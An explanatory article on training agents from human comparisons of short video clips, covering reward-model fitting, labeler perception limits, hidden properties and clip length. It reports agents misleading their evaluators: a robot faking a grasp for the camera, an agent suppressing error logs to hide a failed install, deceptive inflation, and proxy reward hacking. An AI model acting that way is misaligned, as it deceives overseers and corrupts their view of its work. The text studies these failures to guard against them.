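# What people can perceive when they compare clips of machine behavior

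## How a pair of clips becomes a training signal

Engineers train many robots, simulated bodies and game-playing programs by reinforcement learning. The program being trained, called the agent, tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and changes its behavior to collect more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody has a good formula for scoring how well a robot cleans a table or scrambles an egg, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and say which went better. Pairwise comparison uses these judgments to build a reward. A person, called the labeler, watches two short videos of the agent and picks the better one. After hundreds or thousands of these choices, a program fits a reward model, which is a function that scores behavior, so that its scores match the choices as closely as possible. The agent then trains on those scores.

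A trajectory is the full record of what an agent did, as a sequence of states and actions. A segment is a stretch cut from a trajectory, and a clip is the video of a segment. The reward model scores segments, but it is trained to match the judgments of labelers who see only clips, which hold less information. Anything the clip omits from the segment, or the labeler misses in the clip, is also missing from the reward.

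### One comparison in 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described the procedure that researchers still broadly follow. Earlier projects had asked people to compare whole trajectories. This team cut the trajectories into clips of 1 to 2 seconds and asked for far more comparisons. Most of the labelers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm.

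The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should travel to the right. The software draws about ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it will show. Three reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers so far, predict the labeler's choice for every pair, and the software shows the pairs on which they disagree most. Each clip lasts 1.5 seconds. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the screen for another task, in which the clips play side by side above four buttons for left, right, tie and "can't tell". The Hopper instructions put movement of the robot's center to the right first. If the clips are roughly level on that, the one with the higher center wins. Labelers took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average.

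The agent keeps practicing against the current reward model while the team refits that model to new answers. When the team instead collected all its answers at the start, the agent later reached situations that no labeler had judged. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys.

With 700 answers per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human work. The best-known result is a backflip by the Hopper, for which no reward existed. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took about 900 answers and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a clumsier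 flip.

One reason to ask labelers for comparisons instead of scores is that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them. Christiano and colleagues found this especially on the simulated robot tasks. On those tasks the reward model also learned better from comparisons than from exact scores, because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

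### From answers to a reward

The reward model gives each time step of a segment a number, and the sum over the segment is its return. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, converts two returns into a probability. If segment A has return a and segment B has return b, then

P(labeler prefers A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Suppose a = 3 and b = 2. Then exp(3) is 20.1, exp(2) is 7.4, and the probability is 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%. The probability depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of 103 and 102 also give 73%. Equal returns give 50%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%.

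Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it gives high probability to the answers people gave. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler picks A and 1.31 if the labeler picks B. On the simulated robots, one answer covers a whole segment of 15 to 60 time steps, so it takes many answers to determine which steps deserved the credit.

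People also press the wrong key or look away, even when the right answer is obvious. The plain formula doesn't account for this, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are coin flips, which turns the predicted probability into 0.9 × P + 0.05. The 73% becomes 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%. The change matters most when one clip is much better than the other. If the returns differ by 10 and the labeler picks the worse clip, the penalty under the plain formula is 10, and a few such mistakes could distort the whole reward model. With the coin flips included, the penalty never exceeds 3.

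The software treats the two remaining buttons differently. It stores a "tie" as half a vote for each segment, which pulls their predicted returns closer together, and it discards a "can't tell". A labeler who clicks "tie" after seeing nothing useful therefore trains the reward model to treat the segments as equally good. The instructions for the pendulum task told labelers to expect many ties, where the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells", where it had left the screen. They also said to prefer a visible pendulum that has not fallen over one that the labeler cannot see. That rule is practical, but it makes staying in view part of the reward.

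For every task, the labelers read a version of the rule "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Under the Atari instructions, they should ignore how many lives the agent has left and how it got into its situation, and treat the play as average if the agent is already dead when the clip begins. The rule is needed because the formula assigns all the credit to steps inside the clip. A labeler who guesses at what came before or after would credit those steps with events outside the clip.

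The rule also limits what the reward model can learn. On the simulated robots, the model takes the agent's observations and actions as input, including quantities that nobody can see in a clip. It could learn to score those quantities only if the answers depended on them. The team therefore dropped the standard penalty on large joint torques from its tasks.

### Where people still compare clips

Training on human comparisons continues, mostly with few people. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the 2017 formula and the pairs of short clips, but start from as few as ten labeled pairs and use a video model to extend the labels to thousands of similar ones. In *CLARIFY* (2025), the researchers themselves compared 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, giving 20 to 100 answers per run. *Reason-guided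 Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds tags, such as "smoothness" or "safety", that people use to record why they preferred a behavior. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics studies of preference learning save money by replacing people with a programmed reward function. Such a function uses the true return and can't be misled by how a clip looks, so those studies give little evidence about perception.

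Human comparisons are more numerous in evaluation. For *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities made 612 comparisons, each time running two unnamed robot controllers back to back on real hardware and stating a preference. They stood next to the robot and watched whole attempts, so they had more information than a clip provides. *AnyRank* (2026) reports that the *RoboArena* ranking covered 15 controllers by October 2026. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used crowdworkers, who made 8,749 comparisons of simulated robot videos and had to write a reason for each. The researchers found that the written reasons made the labels more accurate. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows three synchronized videos, one of a person demonstrating a task and two of robots trying to imitate it.

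*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behavior and concluded that human verdicts are costly but come closest to the intended task. That cost also leads researchers to replace people with models when comparing clips. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that takes images and text as input, and checks its choices against human preferences. The model describes each video's smoothness, progress and "visually observable contact and effort control" before it chooses. Such a model may detect more than a person would, but it works from the same video.

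### Three ways to a wrong label

A label is wrong here if the same labeler would have answered differently with full knowledge of both segments. A label can contradict a programmed reward without being wrong. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each segment's return printed above it. For some pairs, most of them still chose the segment with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect, which the programmed reward didn't account for.

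Wrong labels have three main perceptual causes, which call for different remedies. The video may lack the necessary information, the difference may be too small for people to detect, or people may miss a difference that is plainly visible.

OpenAI reported that a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead held its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping. Labelers couldn't see the difference because the clip, filmed from a single viewpoint, carried too little information about depth. A property that leaves no usable trace in the clip is a hidden property. If nothing visible goes along with it, labelers' answers about it are no better than chance. Adding more labelers doesn't help, because a majority vote of random guesses is also random.

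Often what people can't see goes along with something they can, and then their errors point in one direction. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that if people see only part of what happened and the training procedure ignores that fact, the best-scoring agent is the one whose behavior looks best to them. The paper proves that such an agent either makes its behavior look better than it is, gives up real performance to look good, or does both. The 2017 formula doesn't protect against this, because its assumption that people choose at random 10% of the time allows only for errors that are equally likely in either direction.

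A difference between two clips can be visible in the video but too small for a labeler to detect reliably. Suppose a labeler watches two clips of a robot arm, one moving at 50 cm/s and the other slightly faster, and has to pick the faster. With invented but plausible numbers, the labeler is right 55% of the time when the speeds differ by 1 cm/s, 75% at 5 cm/s, 90% at 10 cm/s and 99% at 20 cm/s. The curve through these points is called a psychometric function, and it shows the share of correct answers for each size of difference. The discrimination threshold is the difference that people report correctly at some agreed rate. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, give 75% as the usual rate for a choice between two, which makes the threshold here 5 cm/s. Some laboratories use a different rate. Danilova, Takahashi and Mollon (2020), in *How does the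 human visual system compare the speeds of spatially separated objects?*, used 79.4%. A stricter rate gives a larger threshold for the same person.

The Weber fraction is the threshold divided by the size of the thing judged, here 5/50, or 10%. It is useful because it often stays roughly constant, which is known as Weber's law. Most people notice 10 pounds added to a 10-pound weight but barely notice 10 pounds added to a 100-pound one. In *Weber's Law in walking*, Gonzalez-Rubio, Iturralde and Torres-Oviedo (2026) measured the threshold in 39 young adults who walked with one leg moving slightly faster than the other and reported which felt slower. At 0.7 m/s the threshold was 38 mm/s, or 5.4% of the walking speed. At 1.75 m/s it doubled to 78 mm/s, or 4.4% of the walking speed. These people felt the difference in their own legs, so the percentages do not carry over to video. For speeds that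 people see, Danilova and colleagues also found that the fraction is nearly constant over a range, and that people discriminate less well at low speeds.

Accuracy falls gradually as the difference between two clips shrinks past the threshold, so collecting more labels still helps, though it takes many. When people are right 55% of the time, a single answer is nearly worthless, but the majority of 101 independent answers would be right about 84% of the time.

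The Bradley-Terry formula is a psychometric function, with the difference in return in place of the difference in speed. If labelers judge by speed alone, the plain formula fits a return difference of 2.2 when they pick the faster arm 90% of the time, and 0.2 when they pick it 55% of the time. The 55% rate could mean that people hardly cared about the difference or that they hardly saw it, and the reward model is fitted the same way in both cases. A property that matters a great deal but is hard to see therefore gets the same small reward as one that hardly matters.

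For *WorldPhy* (2026), four annotators with robotics experience rated about 2,000 generated robot videos, one at a time, for violations of physics. The violations can be brief and fill only a small part of the frame, so a viewer can miss one that anyone could see if told where and when to look.

Perception researchers call a simple version of this failure a lapse. The observer did not look, or cannot remember which stimulus was which, as *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* puts it, and so guesses even on an easy trial. Trained adults lapse on fewer than 5% of trials, according to Witton and colleagues, so the 10% assumed in 2017 looks high. But the 5% figure understates how often labelers err, because an observer in a laboratory knows which property to judge, while a labeler asked which clip is "better" must also decide what to watch. If every labeler watches the gripper, they all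 miss the elbow that brushes a cup, and adding more labelers will not average out that shared error.

A designer can usually find out which problem a set of labels has. If accuracy jumps once labelers know what to look for, they had failed to notice the difference between the clips. If accuracy rises only when that difference grows, it was too small to perceive. If neither change helps, the clips probably don't show the property, and the designer has to change them or measure the property some other way.

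## Sorting the intended properties into those a clip can show and those it cannot

Before filming clips for comparison, the designer lists every property the finished agent should have and works out what a video would show of each one. For example, the designer of a robot arm that puts cups on a shelf might want the cups to end up upright, the arm to work quickly without hitting anything, the motors to use little power, and the arm to stop if a child reaches in. A video of an ordinary attempt shows the arm's speed and may show whether the cup ends up upright. It shows almost nothing about power use and, if no child was there, nothing about whether the arm would stop for one.

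A designer can test whether clips show a property by imagining two segments that differ only in that property and asking whether their clips would look different. In a simulator, the designer can render both and check. If the clips look the same, or differ only in ways that labelers can't interpret, the property is hidden. Labelers may not point this out, because they can still choose the better clip based on whatever they do see.

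### Properties that leave no usable trace

Torque is the turning force that a motor applies at a joint. People can judge some forces from the way things move, but an arm holding a full kettle motionless looks the same as an arm holding an empty one. If the water weighs 1.5 kg and hangs 60 cm from the shoulder, the shoulder motor supplies about 9 newton-meters more. Energy use is hidden for the same reason, and a motor can heat up and drain the battery while nothing moves.

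Christiano and colleagues dropped the torque penalty from their simulated robot tasks because labelers can't see torques. The "true reward" they used to evaluate their agents no longer included torque, so the experiment gives no evidence that comparisons can teach a robot to move efficiently.

A clip also doesn't show what happens outside the frame, behind an object, or before the clip starts. It doesn't show later consequences either. For example, a lid that the robot screws on crookedly may leak an hour after the clip ends.

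Rare failures are visible when they happen, but labelers may never see one. Suppose the arm drops a cup once in 200 attempts, each attempt lasts a minute, and the software cuts attempts into clips of 1.5 seconds. Then about one clip in 8,000 contains a drop. A set of 700 comparisons shows 1,400 clips. If the software picks them at random, the chance that at least one contains a drop is about 16%.

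Clips also can't show what the agent would do in situations that never came up. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent that pursues the coin and an agent that just runs to the right produce the same clips, and they would behave differently only if someone moved the coin.

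Clips also hide the cause of a behavior, for much the same reason. If the arm stops just as a hand appears, it may have detected the hand, or it may have finished its movement. Reward models can misidentify the cause even when their predictions look excellent. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models for three benchmark tasks predicted unseen preferences accurately, but agents trained on them behaved poorly, even with large amounts of preference data. A designer therefore can't rule out the problem by checking how well the reward model predicts new answers about the same kind of clips.

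### What labelers assume about what they can't see

Labelers often guess a hidden property from experience. Suppose a robot can set a cup down behind a box, out of the camera's sight, where it ends up upright half the time. Labelers are used to competent placements, so they assume it ends up upright 80% of the time. An upright cup is worth 1 and a fallen cup 0. The robot can also place the cup in full view, which always succeeds but carries a penalty of 0.3 for the extra time.

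| | Behind the box | In view |
|---|---|---|
| Average value as labelers judge it | 0.8 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| True average value | 0.5 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |

The reward model learns the labelers' values, so training favors the hidden placement, at a loss of 0.2 per cup. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.1 means labelers pick the hidden placement 52.5% of the time. More labels make the problem worse, because the majority of 101 independent answers would favor that placement about 69% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 about 94%. The agent tries both placements and ends up repeating the one that scores higher, so it can conceal the cup without intending to.

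*When Your AIs Deceive You* generalizes this. Each trajectory s has a true return G(s) and produces an observation O(s), which here is the clip. The labeler forms a belief about what happened, in the form of a probability for each trajectory that could lie behind the clip. Labelers then compare clips by their apparent return:

G_obs(s) = the average of G over all trajectories that might have produced O(s), weighted by the labeler's belief

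The standard procedure assumes that labelers compare true returns. Because they compare apparent returns instead, the reward model learns G_obs, even with unlimited answers. What it learns may differ from G_obs by a constant, which doesn't affect training. For the cup behind the box, G_obs is 0.8 whether the cup stands or falls. Labelers therefore overestimate the return by 0.8 when the cup falls and underestimate it by 0.2 when the cup stands. Since each happens half the time, the average overestimate is 0.4 and the average underestimate is 0.1.

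The paper defines two failures, both relative to the truly best agent. In one, deceptive inflation, the average overestimate goes up and the behavior looks better. For example, putting the cup in the hidden placement instead of the visible one raises the average overestimate from 0 to 0.4 and the apparent return from 0.7 to 0.8.

Overjustification lowers both the average underestimate and the true return. Suppose instead that the hidden placement succeeds 90% of the time and labelers assume 60%. The robot should now place cups behind the box, which is worth 0.9, but labelers value it at only 0.6. Training therefore favors the placement in view, which is worth 0.7, and the robot spends time on every cup showing that the placement succeeded, even though hidden placements usually succeed too.

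The main theorem compares the agent that looks best with the agent that is best, when they differ. If a given trajectory always produces the same clip, the agent that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because average apparent return equals average true return, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. The agent that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return, so its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate smaller. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which the net overestimate must grow by at least as much as the true return falls. For the cup, the net overestimate grows by 0.3 and the true return falls by 0.2.

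The apparent and true returns agree on average if labelers know exactly how the agent behaves and reason perfectly about its environment, because they will then value the hidden placement at 0.5. *When Your AIs Deceive You* calls this case unrealistic, but it suggests a simple partial remedy: telling labelers the measured success rate. Someone would have to keep measuring, because the rate changes as the agent trains.

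### Suspicious labelers and better models of belief

The paper's experiments use two small software tasks and a simulated labeler who sees only a log. In one task, the agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Stopping after the driver is worth 1 in total, installing CUDA successfully is worth 11, and trying but failing is worth −4. If the agent suppresses error messages and the CUDA installation fails, the outcome is worth −5, because people dislike hidden failures. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the labeler can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

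Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the labeler considers both explanations of a silent log equally likely. Installing openly is then worth 3.5 on average. Installing with errors suppressed is worth only 3.0 but looks to the labeler as if it were worth 4.5. The agent trained in the standard way suppressed the errors.

Greater suspicion led to a different mistake. When the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver. But a labeler who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4 and an open attempt at the installation at −2.5, so the agent made an attempt that would probably fail.

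In the other task, neither installing a package successfully nor skipping the installation produces any log output. With a trusting labeler, the agent skipped the installation. With a distrustful one, it installed the package but turned on long status messages that the labeler would rather not read.

The standard method chose the wrong action in all four settings. The researchers then gave the learning program the labeler's exact beliefs, so it could work out which true returns would explain the answers. This version chose the right action in three settings but still suppressed the errors in the other.

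Knowing the labeler's beliefs isn't always enough, because different returns can lead to the same answers. The paper calls what remains undetermined the ambiguity, which consists of every change to the return that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the labeler's belief for every possible observation. In the CUDA task, a successful installation produces the same log with or without suppressed errors. The answers therefore determine only an average value for the two cases, so a reward that strongly favors suppressing errors fits them perfectly.

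In the cup example, suppose the engineers know that labelers believe there is an 80% chance that the hidden cup is upright, and the labelers' answers show that they value the hidden placement at 0.8. Values of 1 for an upright cup and 0 for a fallen one fit these answers, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. So do values of 0.75 for an upright cup and 1 for a fallen one, since 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. An agent trained on the second pair of values would knock cups over behind the box, because a fallen cup is worth more.

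Clips of upright and fallen cups in plain view would settle the question, as long as a cup's value doesn't depend on where it stands. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a similar case in which a person evaluates code and overlooks a security flaw. The feedback then places no constraint on the value of security flaws. If the person also evaluates another piece of code and notices a flaw in it, the feedback determines that value, even though they still misjudge the first piece.

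Once the values of 1 and 0 are established, a reward model that receives the cup's true state would give the hidden placement its correct average of 0.5. But that state has to come from a simulator or a sensor, and a designer who has it could also reward upright cups directly. The comparisons add information about how much people care whether a cup is upright.

Designers seem unlikely to use this approach on a real robot soon, because someone has to specify what labelers believe, and beliefs differ from person to person. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But the theory also assumes that people assign probabilities to entire trajectories. Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with beliefs about a few features, such as "the robot grasped the ball", and suggest estimating them with large pretrained models. Their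 paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. Li and colleagues argue that beliefs specified by hand don't carry over to open-ended tasks.

### Feedback after the consequences

For consequences that appear later, researchers have tried the simpler approach of letting people see the outcome before they judge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. They trained one version on preferences given right after the conversation, and another on preferences that took into account a language model's simulation of what happened after the purchase. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. A language model also stood in for the human judge during training.

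The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Participants needed a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the chatbot for product details. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The true utility is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

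| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so anyone who relied on them alone would have missed the difference. The experiment concerns shopping advice, and it didn't test problems that arise with a robot, such as how to simulate a leaking lid accurately. But the procedure is easy to apply to robots. The designer can wait an hour, or run the simulator forward, and show the result along with the clip.

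### When more labels add nothing

Labelers form a definite but mistaken belief about the cup. When two arms make the same motion but one draws twice the power, the clips don't show the difference, so labelers can only guess which arm uses more.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes this case with a small change to the Bradley-Terry formula. The model multiplies the difference in value between the segments by a number representing how much of that difference the labeler perceives, then converts the result into a probability. The formula is unchanged when this number is 1, but when it is 0, the labeler's answers don't depend on the difference, so they can't show which segment is better, however many are collected.

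In between, the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the multiplier. Suppose the true difference in value is 1 and the designer wants to identify the better segment with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, the designer needs at least 4 labels when the multiplier is 1, at least 324 when it is 0.1, and at least 32,400 when it is 0.01. If changing the clip raises the multiplier for a nearly hidden property from 0.01 to 0.1, the designer needs only a hundredth as many labels.

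Some properties are visible in some pairs of clips but not in others, and this can distort the ranking even when most labelers are right about every pair. In one of Xing's examples, behaviors A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The difference between B and C is obvious in the clips, but the other differences are hard to see. Labelers prefer B to C 88% of the time, but prefer A to B and A to C only 60% of the time. With equal numbers of each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C raises its score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

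### Can a visible property stand in for a hidden one?

Even if labelers can't see torque, those who prefer smooth clips might unknowingly teach a robot to use less of it, because smooth motion often takes less torque than jerky motion. This can work if the reward model receives the agent's actions, as it did in 2017, and labelers tend to reject the segments with high torques.

The substitute fails when the agent can improve what people see without improving what they don't, as with the gripper that only seemed to grasp. An arm that presses hard on the table may slide very steadily, and would then look smooth because it uses more force. The early clips might never include this behavior. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a substitute reward by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy, the behavior that training starts from. As training moves the agent away from that behavior,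 the correlation can disappear.

Competition for limited resources makes this more likely. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an agent that divides resources among several things people value but is rewarded for only some of them. They prove that if the optimization converges, everything the reward leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. In this model, a robot rewarded only for smoothness would use as much power as it could, as long as doing so made its motion any smoother. Leaving power out of the labels can therefore increase the robot's power use.

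A visible step toward the goal can also be a poor substitute for the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can make an agent stay at that step forever. Suppose labelers like to see the robot hold a cup steadily over the shelf, and the reward model gives 0.05 per second for this. Setting the cup down earns 1, but the next cup takes a minute to arrive. A robot that keeps holding one cup earns 3 per minute, about three times what it would earn by setting cups down.

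Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, propose training the agent to do well under the worst reward consistent with a given correlation. Across several environments, this gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that relied on a single substitute. To use the new method for a hidden property, though, a designer must estimate the correlation, which requires measuring the property at least some of the time.

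A designer who wants to rely on smoothness can record torque throughout training and check that it keeps falling as the clips get smoother. Checking only the first few hundred clips isn't enough. Smoothness is probably a safe substitute if the agent can't change one property without the other, but whether that is true depends on the robot's mechanics and should be tested.

### What to do with each hidden property

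The designer can show a hidden property to labelers, measure it and reward it directly, constrain it, or stop claiming that the comparisons taught it. For the robot that shelves cups, the decisions might look like this:

| Hidden property | Possible decision |
|---|---|
| Torque and energy | Record them and subtract a penalty from the learned reward |
| Cup behind the box | Add a camera, or a sensor on the shelf |
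| Reaction to a child's hand | Film tests with a dummy hand, and add an automatic stop |
| One drop in 200 attempts | Count drops over thousands of attempts, and add clips of drops |
| Lid that leaks an hour later | Show the outcome with the clip |
| Why the arm stopped | Change one possible cause at a time and film the results |

Showing the property in the clip lets people keep judging it. A number on the screen is enough, even if the picture is no better. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in the Atari games because it would otherwise have revealed the reward. A designer who isn't running that kind of test can use the same effect by displaying a torque reading. If full information is hard to collect, *When Your AIs Deceive You* suggests combining a few judgments based on it with many based on partial information.

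Measuring the property and rewarding it directly avoids relying on perception, but someone has to decide how much weight to give it. The agent might train on the learned reward minus λ times the energy used, where λ is the number of points deducted per joule. Suppose a careful placement scores 2 points more than a careless one and uses 50 joules more. The careful placement comes out 1.5 points ahead if λ is 0.01, but 0.5 points behind if λ is 0.05. Labelers can't choose between these values from clips that don't show energy use. The scale of a learned reward is also arbitrary, and the 2017 team rescaled theirs to a standard deviation of 1, so a λ that works for one reward model may be badly wrong for another.

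With a constraint, the designer doesn't have to decide how to weigh a property against how good the behavior looks. If the motor controller cuts off at 20 newton-meters, no behavior can exceed that torque. This suits properties with a clear safe limit, but it gives the agent no reason to use less torque below the limit. Ending an attempt as soon as something goes wrong works in a similar way. The original versions of some of the 2017 robot tasks ended when the robot fell over, and the team removed this rule because it gave the agent information about the task that didn't come from the labelers. A designer who only wants the robot to stay upright can keep the rule.

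When none of this is worth the trouble, the designer can leave the property out and say so, as Christiano and colleagues did with torque. If labelers prefer the new shelving robot in 70% of comparisons, the write-up should state that they judged speed and the placement of visible cups, and that nobody tested what the arm does when a child reaches in.

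## Choosing the length of the clips

A clip can be too short to show a property that a longer video would show. A labeler can't tell whether a robot has placed a cup well until the robot lets go, so 1.5 seconds of the reach isn't enough to judge the placement. Longer clips show more events and context, but they take longer to watch, and the labeler has to remember more.

Longer clips also make each answer harder to use. If a robot arm wobbles and then bumps a cup in an 8-second clip, and the labeler prefers the other clip, the answer doesn't show which event led to that choice.

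Longer clips are also more likely to mix good and bad behavior, and labelers may disagree about how to weigh the two. The 2017 instructions gave a rule for this in some tasks. For example, when a simulated arm had to keep its tip near a red dot, labelers were supposed to rank a clip where the tip stayed at a medium distance above one where it was near for a while and far for a while.

### The shortest clip that people can follow

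Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. Shorter clips therefore made better use of viewing time, but people also needed a while just to understand what was happening in them. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length. The team tried to choose the shortest length at which this linear growth had begun, and used 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for the Atari games.

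Some invented but plausible judging times show why the rule makes sense:

| Clip length | Time per answer | Answers per hour | Behavior seen per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 s | 900 | 15 min |
| 1 s | 4 s | 900 | 30 min |
| 1.5 s | 4 s | 900 | 45 min |
| 2 s | 5 s | 720 | 48 min |
| 4 s | 10 s | 360 | 48 min |
| 8 s | 20 s | 180 | 48 min |

Cutting the clips below 1.5 seconds saves no time and shows the labeler less. Lengthening them beyond 2 seconds reduces the number of answers without showing any more behavior per hour.

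Judging time keeps growing as clips get much longer. In *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators marked events in generated robot videos, and a minute-long clip took them five to six times as long as a ten-second one. The 14% of clips longer than forty seconds took up nearly half of the labeling time.

The 2017 rule is about speed, but people can answer quickly without understanding the clip. This may have happened with Qbert, a game in which the player hops between blocks to change their color. With 5,500 human answers, the agent never learned to beat the first level. When a program answered instead, using the game's score, the agent eventually did nearly as well as one trained on the score itself. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of Qbert can be confusing and hard to evaluate. The program didn't have this problem because it only had to add up points.

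The team already knew that short clips of games were hard to follow, and told labelers to play each game for five minutes first. But human answers on the Atari games had other weaknesses, including mistakes, disagreement between contractors and uneven labeling speed. The team didn't report a Qbert run with longer clips, so nobody knows whether longer clips would have helped.

*S-EPOA* (2024) kept the clip length at 1.5 seconds in training simulated robots to run and walk. This is reasonable for running because the movement repeats, so any short stretch is a fair sample of it. But putting a cup on a shelf has a beginning and an end, and most 1.5-second stretches of it show neither.

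### Tests in which programs gave the labels

Most tests of segment length use a program instead of a human labeler, so they show how well the training procedure can use answers about longer segments, but not whether people can give those answers correctly.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, varied segment length from 1 to 20 steps in 30 small delivery tasks on a grid. They expected a trade-off, since a longer segment covers more behavior but makes it harder to tell which step led to the label. In these tasks the extra coverage mattered more. When a program always chose the segment with the higher return, the rank correlation between length and success averaged 0.80. When it chose at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, the correlation was 0.51. But each length got the same number of labels,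 so the 20-step segments contained twenty times as much behavior in total as the 1-step segments.

Length mattered much less when the program judged segments by regret, which measures how far the agent's actions fall short of the best possible ones. Regret takes into account how good the agent's situation is at the start and end of the segment. Suppose a clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. The return is high because nothing bad has happened yet, but the regret is also high because the car is about to crash. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real people's preferences better than return did. People apparently judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next, although the 2017 instructions told them not to. A longer clip would show the crash, so the labeler wouldn't have to predict it.

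Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, derived a formula for the best length when labelers make such predictions. They assume that a labeler judges a segment by the reward within it plus an estimate of how well the agent will do afterwards, and that this estimate is off by at most ν. Each segment has L steps, and labelers view N steps in total before each update of the agent. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is slightly below 1. Then, with probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of the agent's behavior is at most

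1/(1 − γ) × √(L × ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

The first term, sampling error, grows with L because the labeler can watch fewer segments in the same total time when each is longer. The second term, which comes from the labeler's faulty predictions, shrinks with L because a longer segment leaves only the more distant future to predict, and that future has less weight.

For example, let γ = 0.9, ν = 3, δ = 0.05 and N = 10,000. With this γ, the total value can't exceed 10. The limit on the error is 3.2 for segments of 1 step, 1.8 for 10 steps, 1.2 for 30 steps and 1.9 for 100 steps, so the best length is about 30 steps. With ten times as much viewing, the best length rises to about 40 steps, because sampling error matters less.

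The researchers tested this on a simulated running robot, using clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps and six viewing budgets. The best length rose with the budget, as the formula predicts. A program again gave the labels, and it based its estimate of the future on what the agent actually did next.

A designer can't calculate the best clip length from the formula, because nobody knows ν for real labelers. The formula also assumes that the effort of answering depends only on the number of steps viewed. People need some time to understand even the shortest clip, so the best length is probably longer than the formula implies.

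In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on the preferences of two teachers with conflicting aims. To test length, they used programs as the teachers, and each gave 300 answers about a simulated running robot. Agents trained with segments of 1 or 35 steps learned faster at first but soon leveled off, while those trained with 50-step segments kept improving and overtook them. Length also mattered more than how the software selected the pairs. As in the grid tasks, the number of answers was fixed, so longer segments had the advantage of showing more behavior. Christiano and colleagues (2017), who also used a program's labels, similarly found that single frames required significantly more comparisons than clips to reach the same result.

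Adikari and colleagues also labeled some clips themselves. Each of the two human teachers compared 200 pairs of 50-step clips in under 30 minutes, an average of less than 9 seconds per answer. All the clips were the same length, so the run doesn't show whether another length would have worked better for people.

### What people notice and remember in longer clips

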